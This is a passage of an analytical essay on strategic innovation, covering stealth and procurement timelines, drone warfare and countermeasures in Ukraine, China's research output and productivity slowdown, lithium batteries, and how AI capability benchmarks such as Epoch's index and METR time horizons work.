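The result also depends on the measure of progress. Judged by speed, fighters peaked around 1960, since the F-4 could fly at more than twice the speed of sound and the F-35 reaches about 1.6 times. Judged by how close an aircraft can get before radar detects it, they improved enormously. A radar signal weakens as it spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo weakens again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. The range at which a radar detects an aircraft is therefore proportional to the fourth root of how strongly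 the aircraft reflects:

**detection range ∝ (reflection)^(1/4)**

If a stealth aircraft reflects 1/10,000 as much radar energy as an ordinary fighter, a radar that detects the fighter at 200 kilometres detects the stealth aircraft at only 20, which leaves defenders much less time to react.

Large US weapons programmes give some support to the view that strategically important innovation is slowing. Stealth, laser guidance and GPS all date from the 1960s and 1970s, and the F-22 and F-35 mostly refine and combine them. It is hard to name three American military inventions of equal importance from the 1990s and 2000s, though armed long-range drones are a good candidate. Such lists depend on judgement, and the importance of the newest weapons may not be obvious yet, just as it was not obvious in 1971 how important the new weapons of that time would be.

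Dwyer also made a rough comparison with Chinese programmes, based on public reports. China took about 15 years to field its J-20 stealth fighter and about 10 for its Y-20 transport aircraft, while American military aircraft took 6.6 years on average. The American average includes upgrades and simpler aircraft, so the F-22 is a fairer comparison for the J-20. The F-22 took 14 or 20 years, depending on the starting point, which makes the two countries look similar. China was also catching up with an aircraft that already existed, which is usually easier than being first.

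The IOC date also leaves out how many weapons a country gets. The Air Force planned to buy 132 B-2 bombers and 750 F-22 fighters, but received 21 B-2s and 187 F-22s fit for service. The end of the Cold War explains much of the cut. But the cost of long development does not fall when the government buys fewer aircraft, so each cut raised the cost per aircraft and made the next cut easier to justify. In a long war, the number of weapons can matter more than when the first unit was ready, as it has with Ukraine's mass-produced drones.

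## Small drones in the war in Ukraine

Major American weapons programmes are now expected to take about 12 years to reach their first unit. In Ukraine, soldiers and manufacturers describe weekly changes to small drones, and both armies have gone through several ways of controlling them since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. This rapid change is probably the best evidence outside AI against a general slowdown in strategic innovation. But most of the underlying technology is old, and the speed-up has mainly been in adapting it, copying it and making it by the million.

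### From radio control to interceptors

The war's most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that carries an explosive charge. The pilot flies it into the target while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. Hobbyists had raced such drones for years. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) credits Ukraine with pioneering their use in attacks, which Russia quickly copied.

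Jamming was the first effective defence against small drones. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that carries the pilot's commands. Because radio signals weaken with the square of distance, the noise gets stronger relative to the commands as the drone approaches the jammer. If a jammer on a truck is as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, and the drone is 100 metres from the truck and 10 kilometres from the pilot, the noise reaches the drone 10,000 times as strongly as the commands, so the pilot loses control just before impact.

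Manufacturers responded by changing frequencies. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, Molloy reports that FPV drones mainly used two bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that covers that whole range, instead of the roughly 50 megahertz around the old bands, spreads its power about 18 times as thinly. Molloy finds that neither army has enough jammers at the front to cover the full range.

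Fibre-optic drones replace the radio link with a hair-thin cable that unwinds in flight and carries commands and video, so jammers cannot affect the signal. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio warfare, first documented Russian drones of this kind on 7 March 2024. Ukrainian engineers, who had a head start, reproduced the design a week later. One manufacturer told Molloy that it had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022 but that a spool with 500 metres of cable cost $1,000.

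According to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), the price of optical fibre fell from $2 per metre in 2022 to less than a cent, or about $300 for a 50-kilometre spool. By May 2026 the same spool cost about $2,500. An ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, so if one in ten hits its target, each hit costs $3,500. If a fibre-optic drone costs the same $350 plus the spool, and half of them hit, each hit costs $1,300 with the $300 spool and $5,700 with the $2,500 one.

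So price may have limited these drones as much as any countermeasure. Soldiers shoot at them with shotguns or hang nets across roads, but in early 2026 the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, knew of no reliable way to locate or stop them.

Onboard AI lets a drone keep steering toward its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. The pilot chooses the target while the link still works, and the drone's computer then tracks the patch of the image that contains it. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) calls jamming the main reason Ukrainian firms developed such systems. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Her estimate draws heavily on people who build or use the systems,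 so it may be optimistic.

Ukraine uses interceptor drones against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities since September 2022. A Shahed flies hundreds of kilometres to a preset location and costs at least $35,000, far less than the missiles that air defences usually fire. Around 2023, when a Ukrainian instructor proposed using small drones to hunt other drones, soldiers thought it impossible. A Ukrainian unit first brought down a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone in February 2024, and Ukraine made about 100,000 interceptors in 2025.

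On 13 and 14 May 2026 Russia launched 1,567 drones, and Ukraine's air force reported stopping 94 percent of them. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the defence minister, credited interceptors with about 30 percent of the attack drones brought down. One common model, the Sting, costs about $2,300, so Ukraine could use five on each Shahed for a third of what the Shahed cost Russia. Russia may respond with jet-powered drones, which can outrun many interceptors. President Zelensky said in September that captured documents showed a Russian plan to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

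| Step | First use | Answer | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drones | 2022 | Jamming | About a year |
| Jamming of the usual bands | 2023 | Many more frequencies | One to two years |
| Fibre-optic control | March 2024 | Shotguns and nets, only partly effective | No full answer after two years |
| Onboard guidance | In use by early 2025 | Shooting the drone down | No electronic answer yet |
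| Interceptor drones | February 2024 | Faster jet-powered drones | About three years, if Russia builds them in 2027 |

The dates are approximate because armies rarely announce new weapons, but they suggest that the often-quoted cycle of a few weeks is the time it takes to copy a design or change a part. Countermeasures took a year or more to become common along the front, mostly because factories had to make enough of them.

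### Production from 2022 to 2026

Nobody independent counts drones. The figures below combine official claims, plans and, for Russia in 2025, a rough calculation.

| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 | No reliable figure |
| 2023 | 300,000–800,000 | 140,000–180,000 |
| 2024 | About 2 million | 1.4 million |
| 2025 | Up to 4.5 million (FPV only) | About 2.4 million |
| 2026 | 8–10 million | 5.5–7.3 million (FPV only) |

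Ukraine's FPV drone production figure for 2025 is doubtful. Molloy reports that Ukraine made 4.5 million, but Világgazdaság's Hungarian report *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026) gives that number as the target. Molloy also says that Ukrainian forces used a little over 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or roughly 2.5 million in total. The rest may have gone into stock or failed before use, or factories may never have made them.

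For 2026, Zelensky put Ukraine's output at 10 million drones a year, with a goal of 20 million if foreign partners help to pay (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8–9 million FPV drones alone.

Press reports also introduce errors. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) gets the percentage wrong and treats deliveries as production. Deliveries to the ministry had grown to nearly 3.7 times their earlier level, an increase of nearly 270 percent. Deliveries can grow faster than production if the ministry buys drones that brigades or charities used to buy themselves.

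Russia's range for 2026 comes from a Russian official and Ukrainian military intelligence. Deputy prime minister Denis Manturov said in June that Russian firms could make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, as many as they made in a month in 2023. At full capacity, that would be 5.5 million a year. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia plans to make 7.3 million, according to *Росія різко наростила виробництво дронів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. The summary also gives President Putin's figure of 1.4 million for 2024 and average growth of 68 percent in 2025, from Russian official statistics. Together these imply the table's 2.4 million for 2025.

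Both governments have reasons to exaggerate. Russia wants to look inexhaustible, while Ukraine wants allies to pay for its idle factories and to take the Russian threat seriously. Still, it seems true that the two countries made few such weapons before the war and now make millions a year. Shaheds and similar long-range drones are a separate and much smaller category. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's order for them this year at more than 100,000.

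### Why the changes come so quickly

FPV drones use motors, cameras and circuit boards from the hobby market, so a workshop can replace a radio module without redesigning the aircraft. Many improvements are very small. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes a technician in central Ukraine who pointed out that the hollow core of a fibre spool was now useful space.

Soldiers also talk directly to the people who make their equipment. Sweijs and colleagues, who met 28 soldiers, officials and others in Kyiv in 2025, found that brigades tell manufacturers what failed, and that successful changes then spread to other brigades. They compare Ukraine's mix of workshops, charities and army units to a jungle, and Western defence research to a zoo. The Ukrainian state mostly approves and pays for what these groups develop. In the first eight months of 2026 the defence ministry approved 1,526 new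 models of weapons and equipment, about six a day, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

Failures with small drones are cheap. If a batch of 1,000 FPV drones turns out to be useless, the loss is about $350,000, roughly the price of two Javelin anti-tank missiles, and no pilot dies in a crash. The war also makes improvement urgent, because a unit whose drones no longer get through may be overrun.

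How quickly a drone can be redesigned seems to depend on its size and cost. Molloy found that major changes to long-range drones take four to six weeks, longer than changes to FPV drones, although the same war drives both. This suggests that urgency alone would not let a navy redesign its ships every month.

### Fast adaptation or new invention

Sweijs and colleagues describe electronic warfare in Ukraine as rapid adaptation more than fundamental innovation, and the same could be said of the drones. American troops had missiles that trailed a guidance wire by 1970. The Maverick, a missile that locked onto a television image of its target, entered service in 1972, and engineers had worked out frequency hopping by the 1940s. Fibre-optic drones existed two years before they became important, and the main change in between was the price of cable.

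This is a good argument against calling the drones a scientific breakthrough, but whether they are strategic innovation depends on what a state can do with them. A guided weapon for $350 lets an army aim at individual soldiers, which no army could afford to do with missiles. Sweijs and colleagues report that the zone where movement is extremely dangerous is now at least 10–15 kilometres deep, and that tanks mostly fire from well behind the front. That seems better evidence than the popular casualty estimates. Molloy attributes about 80 percent of casualties to drones in one passage and most of them to artillery in another.

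The effect on relative power is less clear, because when both sides adapt quickly, much of their progress cancels out. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told The Kyiv Independent that Russia had closed the gap in drones for a while in 2025, before Ukraine pulled ahead again in 2026. Ukraine recovered partly because of better drones and tactics, and partly because Russia lost access to Starlink satellite internet and failed to recruit enough pilots.

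Justin Bronk, of the British defence institute RUSI, warns NATO against copying Ukraine. His 2025 RUSI essay *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* argues that heavy reliance on drones is causing Ukraine's forces significant problems. In a related interview he said that Ukraine had relied on them out of necessity. He also thinks an army built around drones would play to Russia's strengths, because Russia has the world's best defences against them. Ukraine's gains in 2026 suggest that those defences are weaker than he thought, but his point about necessity still holds, since NATO has air forces that can destroy targets Ukraine has to attack with drones.

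Distance limits small drones too. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, while the longest-range fibre-optic drones reportedly have a range of 65 kilometres. Larger drones can cross such distances, and Ukrainian sea drones have sunk Russian warships, so drones can threaten ships even though no country can build ships the way Ukraine builds drones.

Choosing which drones to buy is harder in peacetime, because there is no enemy to show which designs have stopped working. An army that had filled its warehouses in 2023 with drones using the 868 and 915 megahertz bands would have found most of them obsolete by 2025. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in September 2026 that new technology sometimes overtakes a drone before its purchase is complete.

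### Other armies' attempts to copy it

On 30 September 2026 US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star officer. It would have its own staff, budget, purchasing powers and career paths (Ryan 2026, *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*). Ukraine and Russia already have separate drone forces.

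The Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November that Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress still has to authorise the command, although the memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no law arrives. The project is named after Agincourt, where English longbows beat a larger French army in 1415. (France won the war.)

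A new command can get contracts signed faster, but it can't provide the daily evidence that Ukrainian units get from combat. American purchases are also still small. UA.News reports a recent Pentagon order for 1,320 Ukrainian FPV drones, about 70 minutes of Ukraine's output at the rate Zelensky gives. The order is part of the Drone Dominance programme, whose plan in late 2025 was to buy more than 300,000 drones over about two years, or 11 days of Ukrainian output.

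Japan has ordered drones from the Ukrainian firm SkyFall, and Denmark may make them on its own territory. Older kinds of equipment still dominate European spending, with tanks, frigates and fighter jets taking at least 90 percent of the money for development and procurement, according to Sweijs and colleagues. Armed groups have moved faster than many governments. The Atlantic Council cites reports that Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and China's army have fibre-optic drones.

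### China's output

China makes many of the parts that both sides use, including most of their fibre-optic cable. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and about 38 percent did by 2025. Molloy, however, finds almost total dependence on China for magnets, motors and processors. The two accounts may differ because a motor built in Ukraine with Chinese magnets can count as Ukrainian.

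China's military output is secret. The Chinese company DJI sells well over half of the world's civilian drones. In late 2024 the trade press reported that Poly Technologies, a state-owned firm, had an order for nearly a million small attack drones for delivery by 2026, but outsiders haven't been able to confirm it. Still, if Ukraine can make millions of drones a year under bombardment, partly from Chinese components, China could very probably make more. It would know less about which designs work, since its army last fought a major war in 1979.

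## China's research output and its economy

China's strength in technology goes well beyond drone parts, and its laboratories now spend about as much as American ones. Most of the evidence for the stagnation thesis is American, so strategic innovation could be speeding up worldwide even if American data show a slowdown. China's research has boomed, but its productivity growth has slowed, and economists disagree about how much.

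### A flat country in a faster race

Suppose American laboratories produce 100 important new technologies every decade, while China's produce 20 in the first decade, 60 in the second and 140 in the third. The world's total doubles from 120 to 240. America's output stays the same, but its share falls from 83 percent to 42 percent.

For national power, it also matters how long each advance stays ahead of the rival:

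**advances the rival lacks = new technologies per year × years the rival needs to match one**

If the United States introduces two important technologies a year and China needs 15 years to match each one, the United States has 30 that China lacks. If China learns to match them in five years, that number falls to 10. To Americans, this would look much like a slowdown in innovation, even though they were still inventing at the same rate. They would have to invent three times as fast to get back to 30.

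China can shorten the delay by copying existing technology, which doesn't expand what the world as a whole can do. Its rise could therefore shift the balance of power even if the stagnation thesis is right about the technological frontier. China's rise is evidence against the thesis only where China makes things that nobody could make before.

### Money, papers and engineers

Most figures in this table come from the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), the US government's regular review of research statistics.

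| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending, 2024, adjusted for prices | $1,028 billion | $1,009 billion |
| Research spending, 2024, at exchange rates | About $500 billion | $1,009 billion |
| Share of the world's scientific papers, 2024 | 31% | 12% |
| Share of own papers among the world's 1% most cited, 2022 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Science and engineering doctorates | 53,000 (2022) | 45,000 (2023) |
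| Doctorates in engineering and computer science | 30,000 (2022) | 15,000 (2023) |

The two spending figures for China differ because a yuan buys more in China than its dollar value buys in America. China spent about 3.6 trillion yuan on research in 2024. The market rate was about 7 yuan to the dollar, but a typical basket of goods that cost a dollar in America cost about 3.5 yuan in China. At this second rate, called purchasing-power parity, China spent 102 percent of the American total. The OECD (2026) notes that the parity rate from 2020, about 4 yuan, would put China at 90–95 percent. Neither rate measures the price of research. A Chinese laboratory pays local wages but buys imported microscopes at world prices, so China's true spending is probably a little below America's.

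American research spending rose about 75 percent after inflation between 2010 and 2024, but the number of papers by American authors has fallen since 2021.

American papers are more likely to be highly cited, as the Science Board emphasises, but China publishes far more papers. Applying the 2022 rates to the 2024 totals gives about 14,000 highly cited Chinese papers a year and 7,000 American ones. The American figure rises to about 10,000 if papers with foreign co-authors count in full. The economists Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao found that China had also overtaken the United States in top journals by 2022, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. The American share of papers in those journals fell from 60 percent in 1980 to about 25 percent in 2022, while China's rose from nearly zero to over 35 percent.

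The gap in doctorates is larger than the gap in available engineers, because the United States recruits so many engineers from abroad. People on temporary visas earned 61 percent of American doctorates in computer science in 2024 and 54 percent of those in engineering. About 84 percent of Chinese graduates with American science doctorates are still in the United States ten years later. This is a large advantage, but it depends on immigration policy and on China not offering these graduates better jobs.

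### Patents

China's lead is largest in patents. In 2024 it had 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide (97,990) and the United States had 12.1 percent (15,920), according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. The gap is smaller under a broader definition of AI patents. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) uses one and finds that China's patent office granted 183,302 in 2023 and the American office 48,197. That is a lead of less than four to one, compared with about six to one in the Stanford figures, though the American count includes patents owned by foreigners, who received 53 percent of all American patents in 2024.

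For many years, Chinese local governments paid firms to file patents, so some of those patents are probably worth little. American AI patents receive more than half of all citations to AI patents, but the American patent office granted more AI patents each year than China's until 2020, and older patents have had longer to collect citations. The Science Board makes a fairer comparison, between patents from the same year. Of the AI inventions patented in 2021, 1.73 percent of the American ones and 1.36 percent of the Chinese ones were among the 1 percent most cited. The American advantage in quality is far too small to offset China's larger number of patents.

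### How the Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries

The best-known comparison of strategic research is the Critical Technology Tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. It covers 74 technologies, including drones, batteries and submarine engines. For each one, ASPI takes the most-cited 10 percent of papers from the past five years and ranks countries by how many of those papers each produced.

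China led in 69 of the 74 technologies in 2021–25, up from 66 in 2020–24. The United States led in the other five, assuming no third country led in any. Coughter, writing for the American non-profit SSTI, reports that of the 64 technologies in an earlier ASPI ranking, the United States led in 60 in 2003–07, and China led in 57 by 2019–23.

Counting the technologies in which each country leads exaggerates small changes. The United States most recently lost its lead in natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy, and each of those leads had been narrow. A better sign of China's strength is ASPI's list of 41 technologies with a high "monopoly risk", up from 33 a year earlier. In these, China publishes more than three times as much highly cited research as the next country and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. "Monopoly" is a poor word,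 because anyone can read a published paper. A country could monopolise the factories and experienced engineers needed to use the research, but the number of papers it publishes is weak evidence of that.

ASPI chose highly cited papers partly because they often lead to patents. The Uruguayan newspaper la diaria's *El rastreador de tecnologías críticas y el creciente liderazgo de China* reports that patents cite 80 percent of the papers in the top 0.01 percent. But the tracker uses the top 10 percent, a group a thousand times larger. In the example with 20,000 papers, the 80 percent figure would apply to a group of only two.

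### Testing the tracker against known leaders

ASPI says the tracker measures research effort and points to a country's future level, so a ranking that doesn't match a country's current technology isn't necessarily wrong. But some mismatches seem too large for a delay between research and technology to explain. Iran has ranked third for a decade in research on air-independent propulsion, which lets a submarine stay submerged for weeks. Germany, Sweden and Japan have built such submarines, while Iran isn't known to have one in service. Navies that have the technology have good reason not to publish their research on it.

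Paper counts can also miss work done inside companies. ASPI's 2024 edition put China first in research on space launch, although the American company SpaceX carried most of the mass put into orbit that year. China has also taken the lead in research on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, but American firms make the strongest models and have stopped publishing how they train them. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that companies produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025. A fall in America's share of AI papers may therefore partly reflect secrecy.

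Data on company spending avoid this fault and show a closer race. ITIF (2026) compared firms' research in nine advanced sectors, adjusting for the size of each economy. American firms led in eight of the nine in 2014 but had lost the lead in four by 2024. Both ITIF's and ASPI's data show the United States losing ground, but its position is much stronger in ITIF's data than in ASPI's, where it leads in five of 74 technologies.

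Manufacturing know-how is harder to measure. ASPI's 2024 edition also put China ahead in research on designing and making advanced chips, yet no company in mainland China can make the most advanced ones. Much of TSMC's know-how is its engineers' experience of adjusting hundreds of production steps, which papers don't record. Sales figures don't measure it well either. The Science Board credits China with 30 percent of the value added in world semiconductor production in 2024, ahead of Taiwan's 23 percent and America's 19, but much of that is in older kinds of chip.

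A country's citations can also come mostly from its own researchers. *Paper Tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2024) found that Chinese scientists favour work from their own country in their citations more than scientists in any other major country do, even allowing for how much China publishes. After correcting for this preference, the paper ranked China fourth in citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors also fell from 22 percent in 2018 to 16 percent in 2024, compared with 41 percent for American papers.

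This is probably the most serious objection to the tracker's headline finding, since it could change which country it ranks first in many technologies at once. But citations within China aren't necessarily worthless. If Chinese battery engineers cite one another because they make the batteries, their citations may be a better guide to strategic value than foreign ones. The tracker seems reliable about the scale and direction of Chinese research, but much less reliable about which country is ahead in a particular technology.

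### Slower productivity growth in China

If all this research were making China's economy more efficient, the gains should eventually show up in total factor productivity (TFP). Brandt, Litwack and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Recent Productivity Trends in China* that TFP grew 3.1 percent a year in 2000–09 but only 1.1 percent in 2010–19. Even the lower rate was faster than America's 0.6 percent in 2007–19, but that is to be expected because China was much poorer and could still import better methods from abroad.

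Estimates of China's productivity growth depend on which GDP figures economists use. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy* reports that the 2021 edition of the Penn World Table, a database that economists use to compare countries, showed China's TFP shrinking between 2009 and 2019. The October 2025 edition shows it growing 2.3 percent a year over the same decade, the sixth-fastest rate in the world. The editors had switched from GDP estimates by Harry Wu of Peking University to China's official ones, while hardly changing their estimates of labour and capital.

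Wu's method has weaknesses. He assumes that output per worker in education, finance, government and health care doesn't grow at all, which matters more as services expand. But official figures have problems too. Beijing reported growth of 5.2 percent for the first three quarters of 2025, while Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) put growth for the year at 2.5–3.0 percent. With the same estimates of labour and capital, Rhodium's figure would lower TFP growth by more than two points, enough to wipe out the new Penn figure. (Rhodium disagrees with Beijing mostly about investment, so its figures also imply less new capital, which would offset some of the difference in later years.)

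A more optimistic update, BBVA Research's *A shift-share analysis of productivity growth* (2026), finds that output per worker rose 43.8 percent in 2018–23, almost as much as in the previous five years. That seems too high, because China's official GDP and employment figures imply a rise of only about 30 percent.

The newest estimates for manufacturing come from firms' tax records, weighted to represent the whole sector, rather than from national accounts. Brandt, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *China's Economic Slowdown*, find that manufacturing TFP grew 5.7 percent a year in 1998–2007 and fell 0.2 percent a year in 2010–19. Their definition of TFP is narrower than usual because they separately count labour-saving technology, such as a robot that lets one welder do the work of three.

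| Contribution to growth in manufacturing output, points a year | 1998–2007 | 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-saving technology | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| TFP, narrowly defined | 5.7 | −0.2 |
| Both together | 9.4 | 3.5 |

Chinese factories therefore seem to have adopted labour-saving technology as fast as before. The slowdown is entirely in the other part. This split could change, because it depends on assumptions about how firms respond to wages and on comparing two different datasets. But it makes a collapse of technical progress in Chinese industry look unlikely.

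### Why more research may not raise productivity

The research-intensive part of China's economy is small compared with the whole. Its high-technology manufacturing was worth $2.4 trillion in 2024, about an eighth of GDP. Suppose TFP grows 5 percent a year there and 0.5 percent everywhere else. The national rate would be

**1/8 × 5 + 7/8 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 percent,**

the same as Brandt's estimate for 2010–19. These growth rates are invented, but they show how a country can race ahead in batteries and radar while its average barely moves.

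Much of the money China invested after 2008 went into infrastructure and housing, where returns were falling. The government responded to the financial crisis with a surge of building, and the capital needed per unit of output almost doubled in infrastructure and rose 56 percent in housing. Building another motorway beside a half-empty one adds to capital but adds little to output, so total factor productivity falls.

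China also gains less than it used to when workers change jobs. Suppose a farm worker produces 40 units, a factory worker 200 and a restaurant worker 80. A farmer who moves to a factory adds 160 units to national output, while one who moves to a restaurant adds 40. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy, a University of Cambridge research group, finds that rural migrants are increasingly moving into low-productivity services, partly because advanced industries offer them fewer jobs. Success in advanced technology may therefore have contributed a little to the slowdown.

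Capital and workers also went to the wrong firms. According to Brandt's 2026 figures, manufacturing TFP would have grown 2.2 percent a year in 2010–19 if labour and capital had gone to the firms that could use them best. Worsening allocation reduced that growth by 2.4 points. Before 2007, promising young firms gradually escaped obstacles to getting labour and capital as they grew, but afterwards the obstacles tended to remain. This explains almost half the fall in TFP growth since 1998–2007, and research can do little about it.

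Some of the research may be poor value. Noahpinion's *Five possible reasons why China's productivity slowed down* cites a 2018 study which found that state-owned firms got much less from research than private ones, and a 2021 study by Michael König and colleagues which found that Chinese firms' research raised their TFP only modestly. Firms that once bought foreign machines and copied foreign methods also have to invent more as they approach the frontier, which costs more for the same amount of progress. Chip makers everywhere have faced similar increases in the cost of progress.

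Slow productivity growth will eventually limit what China can spend on its armed forces, as it did in the Soviet Union. But a government can protect a few strategic industries from weakness in the rest of the economy for a decade or two, and doing so has caused some of China's weak productivity.

### Batteries, from Japan to China

China became the leader in lithium-ion batteries without inventing them. Sony sold the first ones in 1991, using a material that John Goodenough's group at Oxford had described in 1980. Japanese firms made over 90 percent of the world's supply around 2000. Chinese makers such as BYD, founded in 1995, competed on price, at first by using cheap labour instead of expensive Japanese machines.

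In 1997 Goodenough, by then in Texas, published a battery chemistry based on lithium iron phosphate. It stores less energy than the nickel and cobalt types, but it is cheaper and less likely to catch fire. An American company, A123 Systems, made batteries with this chemistry, but demand for electric cars in the United States was still too small to keep its factories busy. It went bankrupt in 2012 and sold most of its assets to the Chinese firm Wanxiang.

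China's government created demand for Chinese batteries by tying subsidies for electric cars, from 2015 to 2019, to a list of approved battery makers that left out the big Japanese and Korean firms. CATL, founded in 2011 by engineers who had made phone batteries, passed Panasonic in 2017 to become the largest maker of car batteries. In 2024 it had about 38 percent of the world market and BYD had 17 percent, according to the Korean consultancy SNE Research. The International Energy Agency estimates that China makes more than three-quarters of all lithium-ion batteries.

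Chinese companies also improved the iron phosphate battery. Around 2020, CATL and BYD began building cells directly into the battery pack instead of grouping them in modules first. This left room for more cells, which made up for part of the chemistry's lower energy density. Nearly half of the world's electric-car batteries now use this chemistry, and almost all of those are made in China. In July 2025, China restricted exports of the technology for making the chemistry's key material.

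Batteries also show why such success can look bad in the productivity figures. By 2024 the world's battery factories, most of them Chinese, could make about three times as many batteries as customers bought. Economists count the idle factories as capital that produces nothing, which lowers TFP. But the spare capacity may be worth the cost to a government that expects to need millions of drones, which run on lithium batteries.

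## Frontier AI models

AI is the exception in nearly every version of the stagnation thesis. By the two best-known measures, the strongest models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. But both measures depend on tests that companies train their models to pass, and the companies' spending has grown even faster. There is also fairly good evidence that AI now speeds up its own development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but the company has kept most of that evidence secret.

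### How the two measures work

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with answers that someone can check. Each one is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks on one scale, using a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method starts from a formula for how likely a model is to answer a question correctly. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies to mathematics tests, it is

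**chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability matches the difficulty is right half the time, a model one unit stronger is right 73 percent of the time, and a model one unit weaker is right 27 percent of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known results. Two models can be compared even if they didn't take all the same tests. If one took tests A and B and the other took B and C, their results on B link the three tests.

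Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The highest score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that, which Epoch AI estimates as a 90 percent acceleration. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025, with a margin of error from about 152 to 158.

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish or fail a 12-hour task in minutes.

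*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures for some landmark models. The last column below shows the months between releases divided by the number of doublings.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
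| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the longer set of tasks that METR introduced in 2026, puts the recent pace at a factor of ten a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In the table, however, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was nearly as quick as the latest ones, and progress was slower in between, so part of the acceleration may be a recovery from an unusually slow 2023 and 2024.

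### Where the tests run out

METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR can't estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time without tasks it usually fails. Measured from o1, the interval is consistent with a doubling time of 2.1 to 4.8 months. Even 4.8 months is faster than the earlier seven, so progress still appears to have accelerated despite the uncertainty in this one estimate. But the estimate is too imprecise to show whether progress sped up again in early 2026, and stronger models have come out since. METR can add longer tasks, but a single 100-hour task would take a skilled person two and a half weeks.

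The ECI has a similar problem. In the formula, going from 50 to 73 percent correct and going from 98 to 99.3 percent are both improvements of one unit. On a 300-question test, the second means getting 298 answers right instead of 294, and four mistakes in the answer key would be enough to hide it.

Benchmarks also leave out most ordinary work, where the goal is vague and other people are involved. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on how their own staff use AI. In this data, models manage much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success also grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast. These results are a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can replace a long day's work. They are weaker evidence about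 the pace of progress, because four months is a short period and people tend to give better models harder work, which holds down the success rate.

### Epoch AI's test for a change of pace

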